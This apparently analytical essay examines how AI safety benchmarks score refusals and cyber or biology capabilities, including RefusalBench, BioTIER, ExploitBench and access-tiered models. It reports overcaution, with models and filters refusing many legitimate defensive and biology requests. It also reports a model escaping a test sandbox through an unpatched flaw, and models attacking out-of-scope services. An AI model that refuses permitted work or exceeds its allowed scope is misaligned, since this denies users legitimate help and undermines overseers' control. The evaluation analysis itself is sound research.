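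OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, used the same idea on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the 32 models in OR-Bench's results, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. FORTRESS, which the data company Scale AI published in 2025, covers weapons, political violence and crime, and pairs each harmful prompt with a benign one. A later English and Korean version, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), has 1,235 such pairs. The benign prompt has "similar keywords but innocent intent", and graders use about six yes-or-no questions per task to judge how harmful an answer is.

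Researchers also combine these tests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) takes some of its harmful prompts from FORTRESS and some of its harmless ones from the hardest part of OR-Bench. This still measures how often a model refuses each kind of prompt, but the harmful and harmless prompts are no longer matched, so the two sets may differ in more than their harmfulness.

When Weidener and colleagues asked for help with protein design involving a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 83.6% of requests to design enzymes but only 10.1% of requests to predict a structure. On an unmatched test whose harmful requests all concerned enzyme design and whose harmless ones all concerned structure prediction, a model with these refusal rates would get a J of about 0.74 even if it ignored whether the protein was dangerous.

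### Refusing often and refusing well

To avoid this, Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench from 47 groups of three prompts. Each group keeps the design task the same and changes the protein. The harmless version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses a protein from a serious pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. In May 2026 they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. They calculated J by comparing the dual-use prompts with the harmless ones.

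| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | Rank by refusals | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 2 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 74.6% | 5 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 6 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 7 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 10 | 0.13 |
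| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 19 | 0.00 |

Grok ranks seventh by refusals and first by J. Its 0.11 lead over Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance, since the standard error is about 0.09 if five tries at the same prompt count as one observation. Its lead over Opus 4.7 is much too large to be due to chance.

The comparison between versions of Opus is stronger, because they were all given the same prompts. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 refused everything Opus 4.6 had, plus 23 more prompts, of which 21 were harmless and two borderline. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. A regulator who saw only that overall refusals had risen from 75% to 91% might have thought the model had become safer.

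A second biology test, from SecureBio, had similar results. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gave 52 models 398 prompts that they should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the first group, barely more than Opus 4.6 (94.1%). Opus 4.7 answered only 78.7% of the second group, while most other strongly safeguarded Claude models answered 86% to 89%. The over-refusals were mostly on harmless questions about risky subjects, such as biosafety, rather than on general biology.

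For some other models, refusal rates on harmless prompts differ sharply between the two tests. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of them in RefusalBench and at most about 2% in BioTIER. The type of request may explain much of this difference, since RefusalBench's prompts request detailed design protocols and many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are short and conceptual. A biologist should therefore check what the harmless requests were before relying on an over-refusal rate.

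Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. In RefusalBench it refused nearly everything, but in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and answered almost all the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues reached every model except Anthropic's through an intermediary service, so a filter or fault along the way is one possible cause. Kimi is the most striking example of a high refusal rate with a low J, but Opus 4.7 is safer evidence for the argument.

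BioTIER also shows that the trade-off OR-Bench found is not fixed. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals were now provider blocks, whereas none had been before. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that a model can become safer without over-refusing.

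This seems right for Gemini, at least on these prompts. But BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and less practical than its dangerous ones. A filter that reacted to long, practical questions could therefore block more of the dangerous prompts and few more of the harmless ones, while also blocking many ordinary laboratory questions that the test doesn't cover.

### How much a refusal should count

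J gives the two rates equal weight. Not every reader would, and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, uses a "refusal-weighted mean" instead. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and counts the refusals more heavily. As an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

S = w · h + (1 − w) · (1 − b)

where w is the weight on refusals. When w is 0.5, S equals (1 + J) / 2, so it ranks models in the same order as J. Other weights can change the order. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and answers 95%:

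| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 91.5 | 81.5 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 93.3 | 80.8 | 95 |

Model B scores higher than model A when the weight is below 0.7, and model A scores higher when it is above. A single published score therefore reflects the preference of whoever chose the weight. Above a weight of about 0.92, the model that refuses everything beats both of the others, as the last column shows, so adding harmless requests to a test solves the original problem only if they count for enough of the score.

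The ranking of real models can also depend on the weight given to refusals. On the RefusalBench figures, Grok 4.20 leads Sonnet 4.6 if that weight is below about 0.62, and Sonnet leads if it is higher. Both rates are worth publishing next to the combined score so that readers can apply their own weights.

Percentages also don't show how many people each error affects. Suppose a service receives 100,000 security questions, of which 100 are harmful. Model A stops 15 more of the harmful questions than model B, but it also turns away 34,965 more of the harmless ones. Someone who prefers model A for this service must think that stopping one more harmful question is worth turning away about 2,300 more harmless ones.

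That could be reasonable if the harm is a pandemic. It is harder to defend for everyday security questions, which come overwhelmingly from developers, students and defenders, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Oathout and colleagues, who test models for Scale AI, count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They also write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

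Artificial Analysis's index combines five tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench. It avoids part of the disagreement by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes a heavy weight on refusals easier to justify, but the index therefore offers little guidance on dual-use requests.

The index also tests closed and open models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis sends requests for closed models to the developer's own service, but runs open models on its own machines without separate filters. Someone trying to misuse a model would face roughly the same conditions, so the comparison is useful to a regulator. A company that adds its own filter to an open model could have a safer product than the score suggests.

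### Which requests count as harmful

J also depends on which requests the testers put on the harmful side. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had three very different results:

| Harmful requests | Share refused | J |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use prompts in RefusalBench | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Dangerous prompts in BioTIER | 45.5% | About 0.44 |
| RefusalBench's separate set of plainly harmful prompts | 96.0% | 0.92 |

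The last row comes from 15 openly harmful prompts with no stated protective purpose. On that set, Gemini rises from eighth place to second. It seems to refuse obviously dangerous requests and help with most requests that could serve research. That might satisfy a regulator who worries about crude attempts at misuse, but not one who worries about skilled people with plausible cover stories.

Experts disagree about whether models should refuse some of these requests. One dual-use prompt in RefusalBench asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and J counts a refusal as correct. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) asks for short proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, and counts this as routine work because developers of antivenom do something similar. The toxins differ, and US rules control the bacterial one, but a molecule that binds to either toxin can be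 a step towards a treatment. A model that refuses both requests gains credit on the first test and loses it on the second. By the standard of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, some of the dual-use refusals that earned Claude and Grok a high J are mistakes.

BioTIER deals with this by dividing its 542 prompts into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody |
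| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

A model that refused the first two sets and answered the third would have a perfect score for the general public. For a verified researcher, it would refuse 149 of 293 legitimate requests, or 51%. Dividing the prompts into sets is still a matter of judgement. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts and several reviewers had to approve each one, but Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts can disagree about where the threshold of risk lies.

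Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. On the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench, Gemini gave a full answer 16% of the time and a partial answer, with warnings or omissions, 64% of the time. The 17% in the table includes only outright refusals. If partial answers also counted, Gemini's refusal rate would be about 81%, almost the same as Grok's. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts would probably rise as well, so its J might improve by much less.

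Some developers now aim for such partial answers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as it safely can, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. One of its examples is a question about the energy needed to ignite fireworks, which someone could ask to plan a display or to build a bomb. Counting refusals cannot distinguish a safe partial answer from one that includes the dangerous information.

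### When the harmless request looks more dangerous

BioSecBench-Refusal, from July 2026, is designed so that a task's wording is a poor guide to its danger. Its 61 Routine tasks come from published research and often contain words such as "pathogen". Its 46 Red-Team tasks sound ordinary but conceal a hazard. In one, the user asks for advice on producing a protein and attaches its sequence. The request never mentions danger, and only someone who studies the sequence would find that the protein is a toxin. Wintermute and colleagues call this a paired test, but the two sets are not matched one to one.

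Sixteen configurations, each a model in a particular agent program, ran three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks, which are legitimate work, and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks, which conceal hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks, so nearly every J was negative. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both sets.

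Most of the refusals were provider blocks. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only another 4%. A filter that mainly reads the request is unlikely to find a hazard in an attached file.

The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the configurations. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because it could also arise if some models are just stricter than others. For example, three models that refuse 10%, 30% and 50% of harmless tasks and 40%, 60% and 80% of harmful ones have a correlation of 1, even though each distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones reasonably well, with a J of 0.3. The higher refusal rate on the Routine tasks is better evidence for the explanation.

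In RefusalBench, alarming words tend to appear in the requests a model should refuse, while in BioSecBench-Refusal they tend to appear in those it should answer. RefusalBench checked that prompts at its three levels of risk were similar in length and that no technical term appeared at only one level. But its published example of a dual-use prompt still calls the target a "toxin" and a "select agent", the US term for a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. A filter that reacts to such words could therefore do well on RefusalBench and badly on BioSecBench-Refusal. This may be part of why Opus models refused all the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench but let many concealed hazards through. A developer who tuned a filter on only one of these tests could make it worse on the other.

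Computer security has the same problem, because defenders have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the requests, although every request was legitimate. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack, but none for help reading logs.

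Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students claimed to have permission, with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a claim. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a task sounded risky, which would explain some of the gap. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

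That suggests the claims themselves caused most of the gap, but the test may exaggerate the effect. From the description, the team seems to have rewritten only the prompts that models had refused. If so, the refusal rate could only fall, and it would have fallen somewhat even without the rewriting, because some refused prompts would get an answer on a second try. Resending the original prompts would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

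Attack words such as "exploit" cannot explain most of the refusals in the study, although Campbell (2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI. Models refused prompts with these words 2.7 times as often, but the published rates imply that only about 36 of the 291 refused prompts contained one. The most dramatic figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of permission, but the rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts. In the paper, a program that used the overall meaning of a prompt predicted refusals much better than one that used attack words and claims of permission.

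There is also a case for ignoring claims such as "I am a penetration tester", since an attacker can type the same sentence. Oathout and colleagues do this when they grade a conversation, judging what the user asks for instead. Ignoring the claim would still be better for defenders than treating it as a reason for suspicion.

Campbell and colleagues tested no harmful requests, so a model that refuses nothing gets the best result, just as a model that refuses everything does on a test with only harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest refusal rate, at 6.6%. In RefusalBench, the same model refused only one of 75 attempts at the plainly harmful prompts. A security team could reasonably choose it for its own work, but a regulator would be wrong to take its low refusal rate as a sign of good judgement.

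### Concealed hazards and the skill to find them

A model can refuse a concealed hazard on purpose only if it finds it. The Red-Team tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal therefore measure ability as well as willingness. Let s be the chance that a model spots the hazard and r the chance that it refuses once it has. If it never refuses a task whose hazard it missed, the share it refuses is s × r. Two invented models show the difficulty:

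| | Spots the hazard | Refuses after spotting it | Red-Team tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 24% | 100% | 24% |
| Model D | 80% | 30% | 24% |

Models C and D each refuse 24% of the tasks. Model C always refuses when it recognises a danger, but it misses most of the dangers. Model D usually recognises the danger and helps anyway. Training model C in biology would make it refuse more, while model D would need different safety training. A regulator should worry more about model D, because it can understand dangerous work and still helps with it.

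Wintermute and colleagues also asked models to judge the tasks instead of doing them. To get credit on a Red-Team task, a model had to reject it and give a correct reason. GPT-5.5 and Grok models did so on 14.5% to 19.6% of the tasks, compared with a 13% refusal rate when asked to do them. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning can uncover threats that filters miss, but they call the estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests before the model could consider them.

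The improvement may also reflect a greater tendency to reject tasks of any kind. GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the Routine tasks when asked to judge them, but refused only 4% when asked to do them. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different agent programs. Still, a gain of a few points on the hazards is not worth much if the model also rejects 16 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks.

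The danger of a model's answers also depends on its ability. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in BioTIER, but the test does not check whether the answers were correct or usable. Marshall and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on access to information. A weak model that answers every question may be less dangerous than a strong one that answers a tenth of them. A high J does not show that a model has low ability either.

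Someone has to read an answer to judge how dangerous it is. Oathout and colleagues grade the request before they see the response, because a harmless answer can make a bad request look innocent. They then grade how much closer the response brings the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the program and find a target, while one who gets a working program only has to find a target. They tested six models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse and counted a response as a violation only if it was offensive and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, and the two best closed models did so on under 1%. However, an AI model did the grading, and it judged the text of single replies. Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing the model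 as an agent that writes and runs code, and having security experts examine what it builds.

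## Choosing tasks by their use: defence, attack and harmless substitutes

Counting refusals more carefully does not change the task, so readers can still disagree about whether a high score is good. Testers can avoid some of this disagreement by choosing different tasks. They can score finding a flaw separately from exploiting it, test defensive work directly, or replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skill.

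### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, scores very differently on finding flaws and on exploiting them. Some of the evidence is from a test based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds odd inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. Anthropic chose about 830 starting points in 228 programs. At each one, the model gets a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find a flaw and get as far as it can towards an exploit. It earns 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.

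The Firefox test in the table is the one described earlier, with 250 trials per model. Anthropic ran both tests with its filters off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a full exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, trials with a full working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

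Based on the first row, a company that wants to find flaws in its own code could treat Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as equals. A regulator would care more about the second and fourth rows, where Mythos 5 is well ahead. The OSS-Fuzz exploit counts are small, and two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time, but the Firefox gap is far too large to be due to chance.

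Anthropic concludes from both tests that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Only OSS-Fuzz supports this, because the Firefox test gives the model a set of crashes that an earlier model had already found. What the Firefox test separates is two stages of exploitation:

share with a full exploit = share with partial control × share of those that go on to a full exploit

Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 trials and finished the exploit in 131 of them, or 60%. Mythos 5 finished 221 of 225, or 98%, and Opus 4.8 finished 22 of 172, or 13%. Almost all of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 therefore comes from the last stage, finishing the exploit.

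SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That may have helped, but Opus 5 still produced six times as many full Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes such gains to the model's general improvement, so a developer that leaves out offensive training still has to test for offensive skill.

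A model that is worse at writing exploits can still be good at other kinds of attack. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. It judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small, poorly secured company networks once they had initial access. On one range, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need to write a difficult new exploit. A regulator who relied on the exploit scores alone would underestimate Opus 5's ability to carry out attacks.

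The filters on the public version of Opus 5 follow a similar division. They let anyone search source code for flaws, but according to SecurityWeek they block exploit writing, penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to test its defences) and searches of compiled programs for flaws. When Anthropic tested the filters on samples of real traffic, Opus 5's blocked far fewer source-code searches than Fable 5's, but only slightly fewer searches of compiled programs.

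The OSS-Fuzz scores do not directly apply to this public version. Each task requires the model to find a flaw and start exploiting it, so a filter could stop a run because of the exploitation. To measure how well the public version finds flaws, testers would need a task that ends when the model reports one.

### What graded steps add to a pass rate

ExploitBench divides exploitation much more finely, with 16 points in five tiers. A model earns points for steps between reaching the faulty code and running the attacker's own code: causing a crash, getting a foothold inside V8's internal sandbox, reading and writing memory at will, and redirecting the program. Automatic checks repeat each result with the memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by copying an address that worked once.

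Anthropic reports average points and the number of complete exploits. The averages below are for runs with reminders to keep going, and the exploit counts are for all 410 runs per model.

| Model | Average points out of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |

A simple pass rate would put Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, a smaller model, at almost zero. The points show that both made some progress, with Opus 4.8 about a third of the way up the scale. A regulator could have seen from this that a somewhat better model might start to finish exploits. Opus 5 began finishing them two months after Opus 4.8's release.

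The average also has a weakness, because it counts every step equally. Suppose one model gets 8 points on every flaw and never completes an exploit, while another gets 16 on half the flaws and nothing on the rest. Both average 8, but the second can attack half the targets. The two columns are therefore most useful together. Opus 4.8 has about half of Mythos 5's average but under 2% of its complete exploits, so a reader who saw only the average would greatly underestimate the difference.

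Strong models can also reach the top of the scale. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench at its launch in September. Two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's own version of the test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome. The two versions may differ in their scoring as well as their flaws, but the lower score leaves room to measure better models.

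*ExploitGym* uses a simpler way to separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. Each task supplies a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model must turn the flaw into an exploit that reads a secret file. When the test first appeared, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

A model sometimes reads the secret through a different flaw from the one supplied, so an AI judge checks which flaw it used. In Anthropic's runs, each model judged its own attempts. A lenient judge would raise its own score, so comparisons between models would partly reflect how leniently they judge. Using one judge for every model would remove that difference.

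Developers already distinguish between the stages of an attack in their risk ratings. GPT-5.6 could find flaws and produce parts of exploits, but it could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the highest level on its cyber risk scale. A single "cyber skill" score would not have supported that rating.

### Testing defensive work

BountyBench measures attack and defence on the same flaws. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built it from 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. It has three kinds of task:

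- **Detect:** find a flaw in the system without being told what it is.
- **Exploit:** attack the system through a flaw that the task describes.
- **Patch:** repair a described flaw so that the attack fails and the system still works.

Three of the agents had much higher scores for patching than for exploiting, with up to three attempts at each task:

| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90.0% |
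| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |

These tools are built for programming, and a patch is ordinary programming work. Agents in the researchers' own, more general software scored more evenly, with 17.5% to 67.5% for exploits and 25% to 60% for patches. The balance therefore depended on the tools as well as the model. Refusals would also lower exploit scores more often than patch scores, so a model with a high patch score and a low exploit score may still have offensive skill.

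The detection tasks were much harder. The best agent, Codex CLI with o3, succeeded on five of 40 (12.5%). All these results are for models from 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones, but the design still lets a security team and a regulator look at different scores from the same test.

Much defensive work is monitoring and investigation rather than repair. A company's security operations centre watches for attacks, examines suspicious programs and works out who might be behind them. CyberSOCEval, a 2025 test from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions to cover two parts of this work. For malware analysis, the model gets a record of what a malicious program did when someone ran it in isolation. For threat intelligence, it gets published reports on attackers and has to connect their details. Several options can be correct, which makes guessing much less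 effective.

The models tested in 2025 got well under half of the malware questions right and about half of those on threat intelligence. Reasoning at length before answering helped models less on these questions than it does in mathematics or programming. A regulator has less reason to want a low score here than on ExploitBench, since recognising malware is mainly a defender's job. An attacker could still use the skill to predict what a defender will notice. The questions test only analysis, so a good score does not show that a model would contain an attack in time.

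*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of finding and reporting flaws in a program. A model gains points for severe, usable findings, a working demonstration and a good written report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A maintainer needs those details to repair the flaw, while an attacker working alone does not. The test is only partly defensive, though, because it also gives points for the working demonstration.

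### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

In biology, testers often can't use the real task. Asking a model to design a weapon would provoke refusals, and a good answer would be dangerous to keep. Testers can instead choose a harmless task that needs much of the same knowledge and planning.

Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 in an exercise on a plant pathogen. Six two-person teams worked with the model: three of specialists in the field and three of generalist scientists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. The teams spent 16 hours on work that would otherwise take an estimated 40 to 95 working days.

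Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that the teams worked 20 to 48 times as fast. If the estimate is for one person rather than two, the saving in labour is half as large. Both figures depend on the estimate, and experts are bad at guessing how long unfamiliar projects take.

The comparison between the teams is also weak. Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better with the model, because generalists would take the first two places one time in five if the ranking were random. It matters more that the specialists had no clear advantage, which would be surprising if the work depended mainly on knowledge that only they had.

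A plant scientist would welcome this result because it suggests that a small team could work on a crop disease without first recruiting a rare specialist. Anthropic took the same result as the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might help people develop new biological weapons, because the shortage of specialists is one of the main barriers to doing so. Replacing the dangerous task with a harmless one made the test safer to run, but the score was no easier to interpret.

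Whether the result applies to weapons depends on how much the two kinds of work have in common. If the harmless task leaves out the hardest part of the dangerous one, the score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The score can also understate the danger if the model knows less about plants than about human diseases. The exercise was somewhat reassuring because Mythos 5 was weak at producing new ideas, a weakness Anthropic cited when it decided that the model could not replace weapons experts.

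Anthropic also used harmless substitutes to judge Opus 5. One was designing sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. Another was predicting which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package their contents. On Anthropic's automated tests for chemical and biological risk, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 stronger in this field because of other evidence, so a regulator who ranked the two by the automated tests alone could reach the opposite conclusion.

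### Where defence and attack overlap

Scoring defence and attack separately can't fully distinguish them, because both start with finding a flaw. Opus 5's 79.4% on OSS-Fuzz is therefore not a purely defensive score. Anthropic's rule for source code helps with private programs, whose code attackers usually lack, but anyone can read the code of an open-source program.

Defenders also need exploits. When a company has hundreds of reported flaws, working exploits show which ones are serious. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that security teams have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and criticises AI developers for avoiding offensive skills altogether. Its argument is a good reason not to assume that a low exploit score is good for every reader, though it doesn't settle who should be able to use these skills.

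Even a patch, the most clearly defensive product, can help an attacker. It shows which lines were wrong, and people who haven't installed it still have the flaw. ExploitBench uses this by giving the model the patch along with the vulnerable program. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to escape from a sandbox. The model found a fix that the sandbox's developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began, recognised that the installed version still had the flaw, and built an attack from it.

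How much harm this does depends on how fast each side moves. Suppose half of the remaining users install a patch each week. The share still exposed after t days is

exposed share = 0.5^(t/7)

If attackers need 14 days to turn the patch into an exploit, 25% of users are still exposed when the exploit is ready. If a model cuts that time to one day, 91% are. Defenders could also use AI to install patches faster. If half of the remaining users installed the patch each day, only 50% would be exposed after one day. The model writes the same patch and gets the same score for it in all three cases.

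### A score belongs to a model and an access level

Attackers and defenders can use the same skills, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, decides who may use them. Its programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for common defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and a Red tier for approved penetration testing and exploit development. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the programme expanded after many defenders had faced high refusal rates.

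In August, OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced security requests, such as getting past a login check or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on. Daybreak Blue removed the filters, but the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused most requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

The gap between 95.0% and 2.0% is mostly a difference in willingness. On ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the usual limit of 300 turns, so a customer who took the gap as a measure of skill would wrongly expect GPT-5.6-Cyber to do better.

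OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, introduces a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training for security work. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, a post on a Korean developer forum, collects the figures from OpenAI's announcement and system card:

| Test | Astra, default safeguards | Astra, reduced refusals | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 0.0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
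| Finding flaws in web applications without source code | 0.0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| Analysing compiled programs | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Attacking remote applications through known flaws | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |

The first two columns show the same model at different access levels. On ExploitGym, changing the access level raised its score by 42.4 points, while the further training in GPT-6 Cyber added only 6.1. Android Central reported 42.4% as Astra's result in September, when the public version was limited to defensive tasks. A member of the public running the same test with the default safeguards would have got a score of zero.

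OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score as a 51% improvement on GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored 32.1%. Park points out that most of the improvement came from the newer underlying model. Astra with reduced refusals accounts for 10.3 of the 16.4 points gained.

The last row is different because Astra refused every task, even with reduced refusals, so its zero doesn't measure its ability. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task and scored 94.7%, which implies that there were 19 tasks. With so few tasks, the exact percentage is uncertain, but it is clearly well above zero. Without GPT-6 Cyber's result, a regulator might have concluded from Astra's zero that the underlying technology couldn't do these tasks.

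Outside testing found less difference between the two models. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, Astra solved 96 of 288 challenges and GPT-6 Cyber solved 90, a gap small enough to be chance. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that Irregular considered them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long, multi-step tasks. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber would therefore do little to contain the skill if Astra were available with reduced refusals, but OpenAI restricts both.

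The names of the access levels can also mislead. OpenAI's chart labels the middle column "Daybreak Blue", but Park reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra keeps its standard safeguards for ordinary Blue customers and refuses less only with Red approval. A security team with Blue access could expect to score 42.4% and get a result much closer to 0.0%. OpenAI was widening a trial of Astra for Blue customers at the time, so this may change.

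Readers should agree that a lower score is better on one of OpenAI's launch tests. The test gives the model a hard target surrounded by services that are easy to break into but outside the permitted scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and zero for Astra. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero, according to Riley. A company that hires a penetration tester wants this rate to be low as much as a regulator does, even though they disagree about whether a high number of exploits is good.

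Testers outside the companies need to state the access level too. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. The range has stronger defences than earlier ones, and its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. The institute disabled the cyber safeguards and notes that the results do not reflect public use. The results are evidence of what someone could do with full access, but the public version of Astra could still score zero on the range.

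Who gains from a restricted model depends on who gets approval. Riley reports that researchers in early work with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has repaired many of them. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that such a head start is useful but argues that it mainly protects companies that can afford the process. Those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers often have no security budget. OpenAI is extending early access to Astra to individual researchers, which may help some maintainers. A maintainer without approval still has to plan around the first column of the table, while an attacker who gets a similar model without safeguards would have the abilities in the second or third.

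## How the scores are used in decisions

Developers turn scores into decisions by setting thresholds. They describe a harm they want to prevent, work out which abilities would help someone cause it, and state what they will do once a model has those abilities. For cyber risks, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends writing out the "kill chain", the series of steps an attacker has to complete. This helps show which scores matter, because a modest score on the step that usually stops attackers could add much more danger than a high score on a step they already find easy.

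### Anthropic's thresholds

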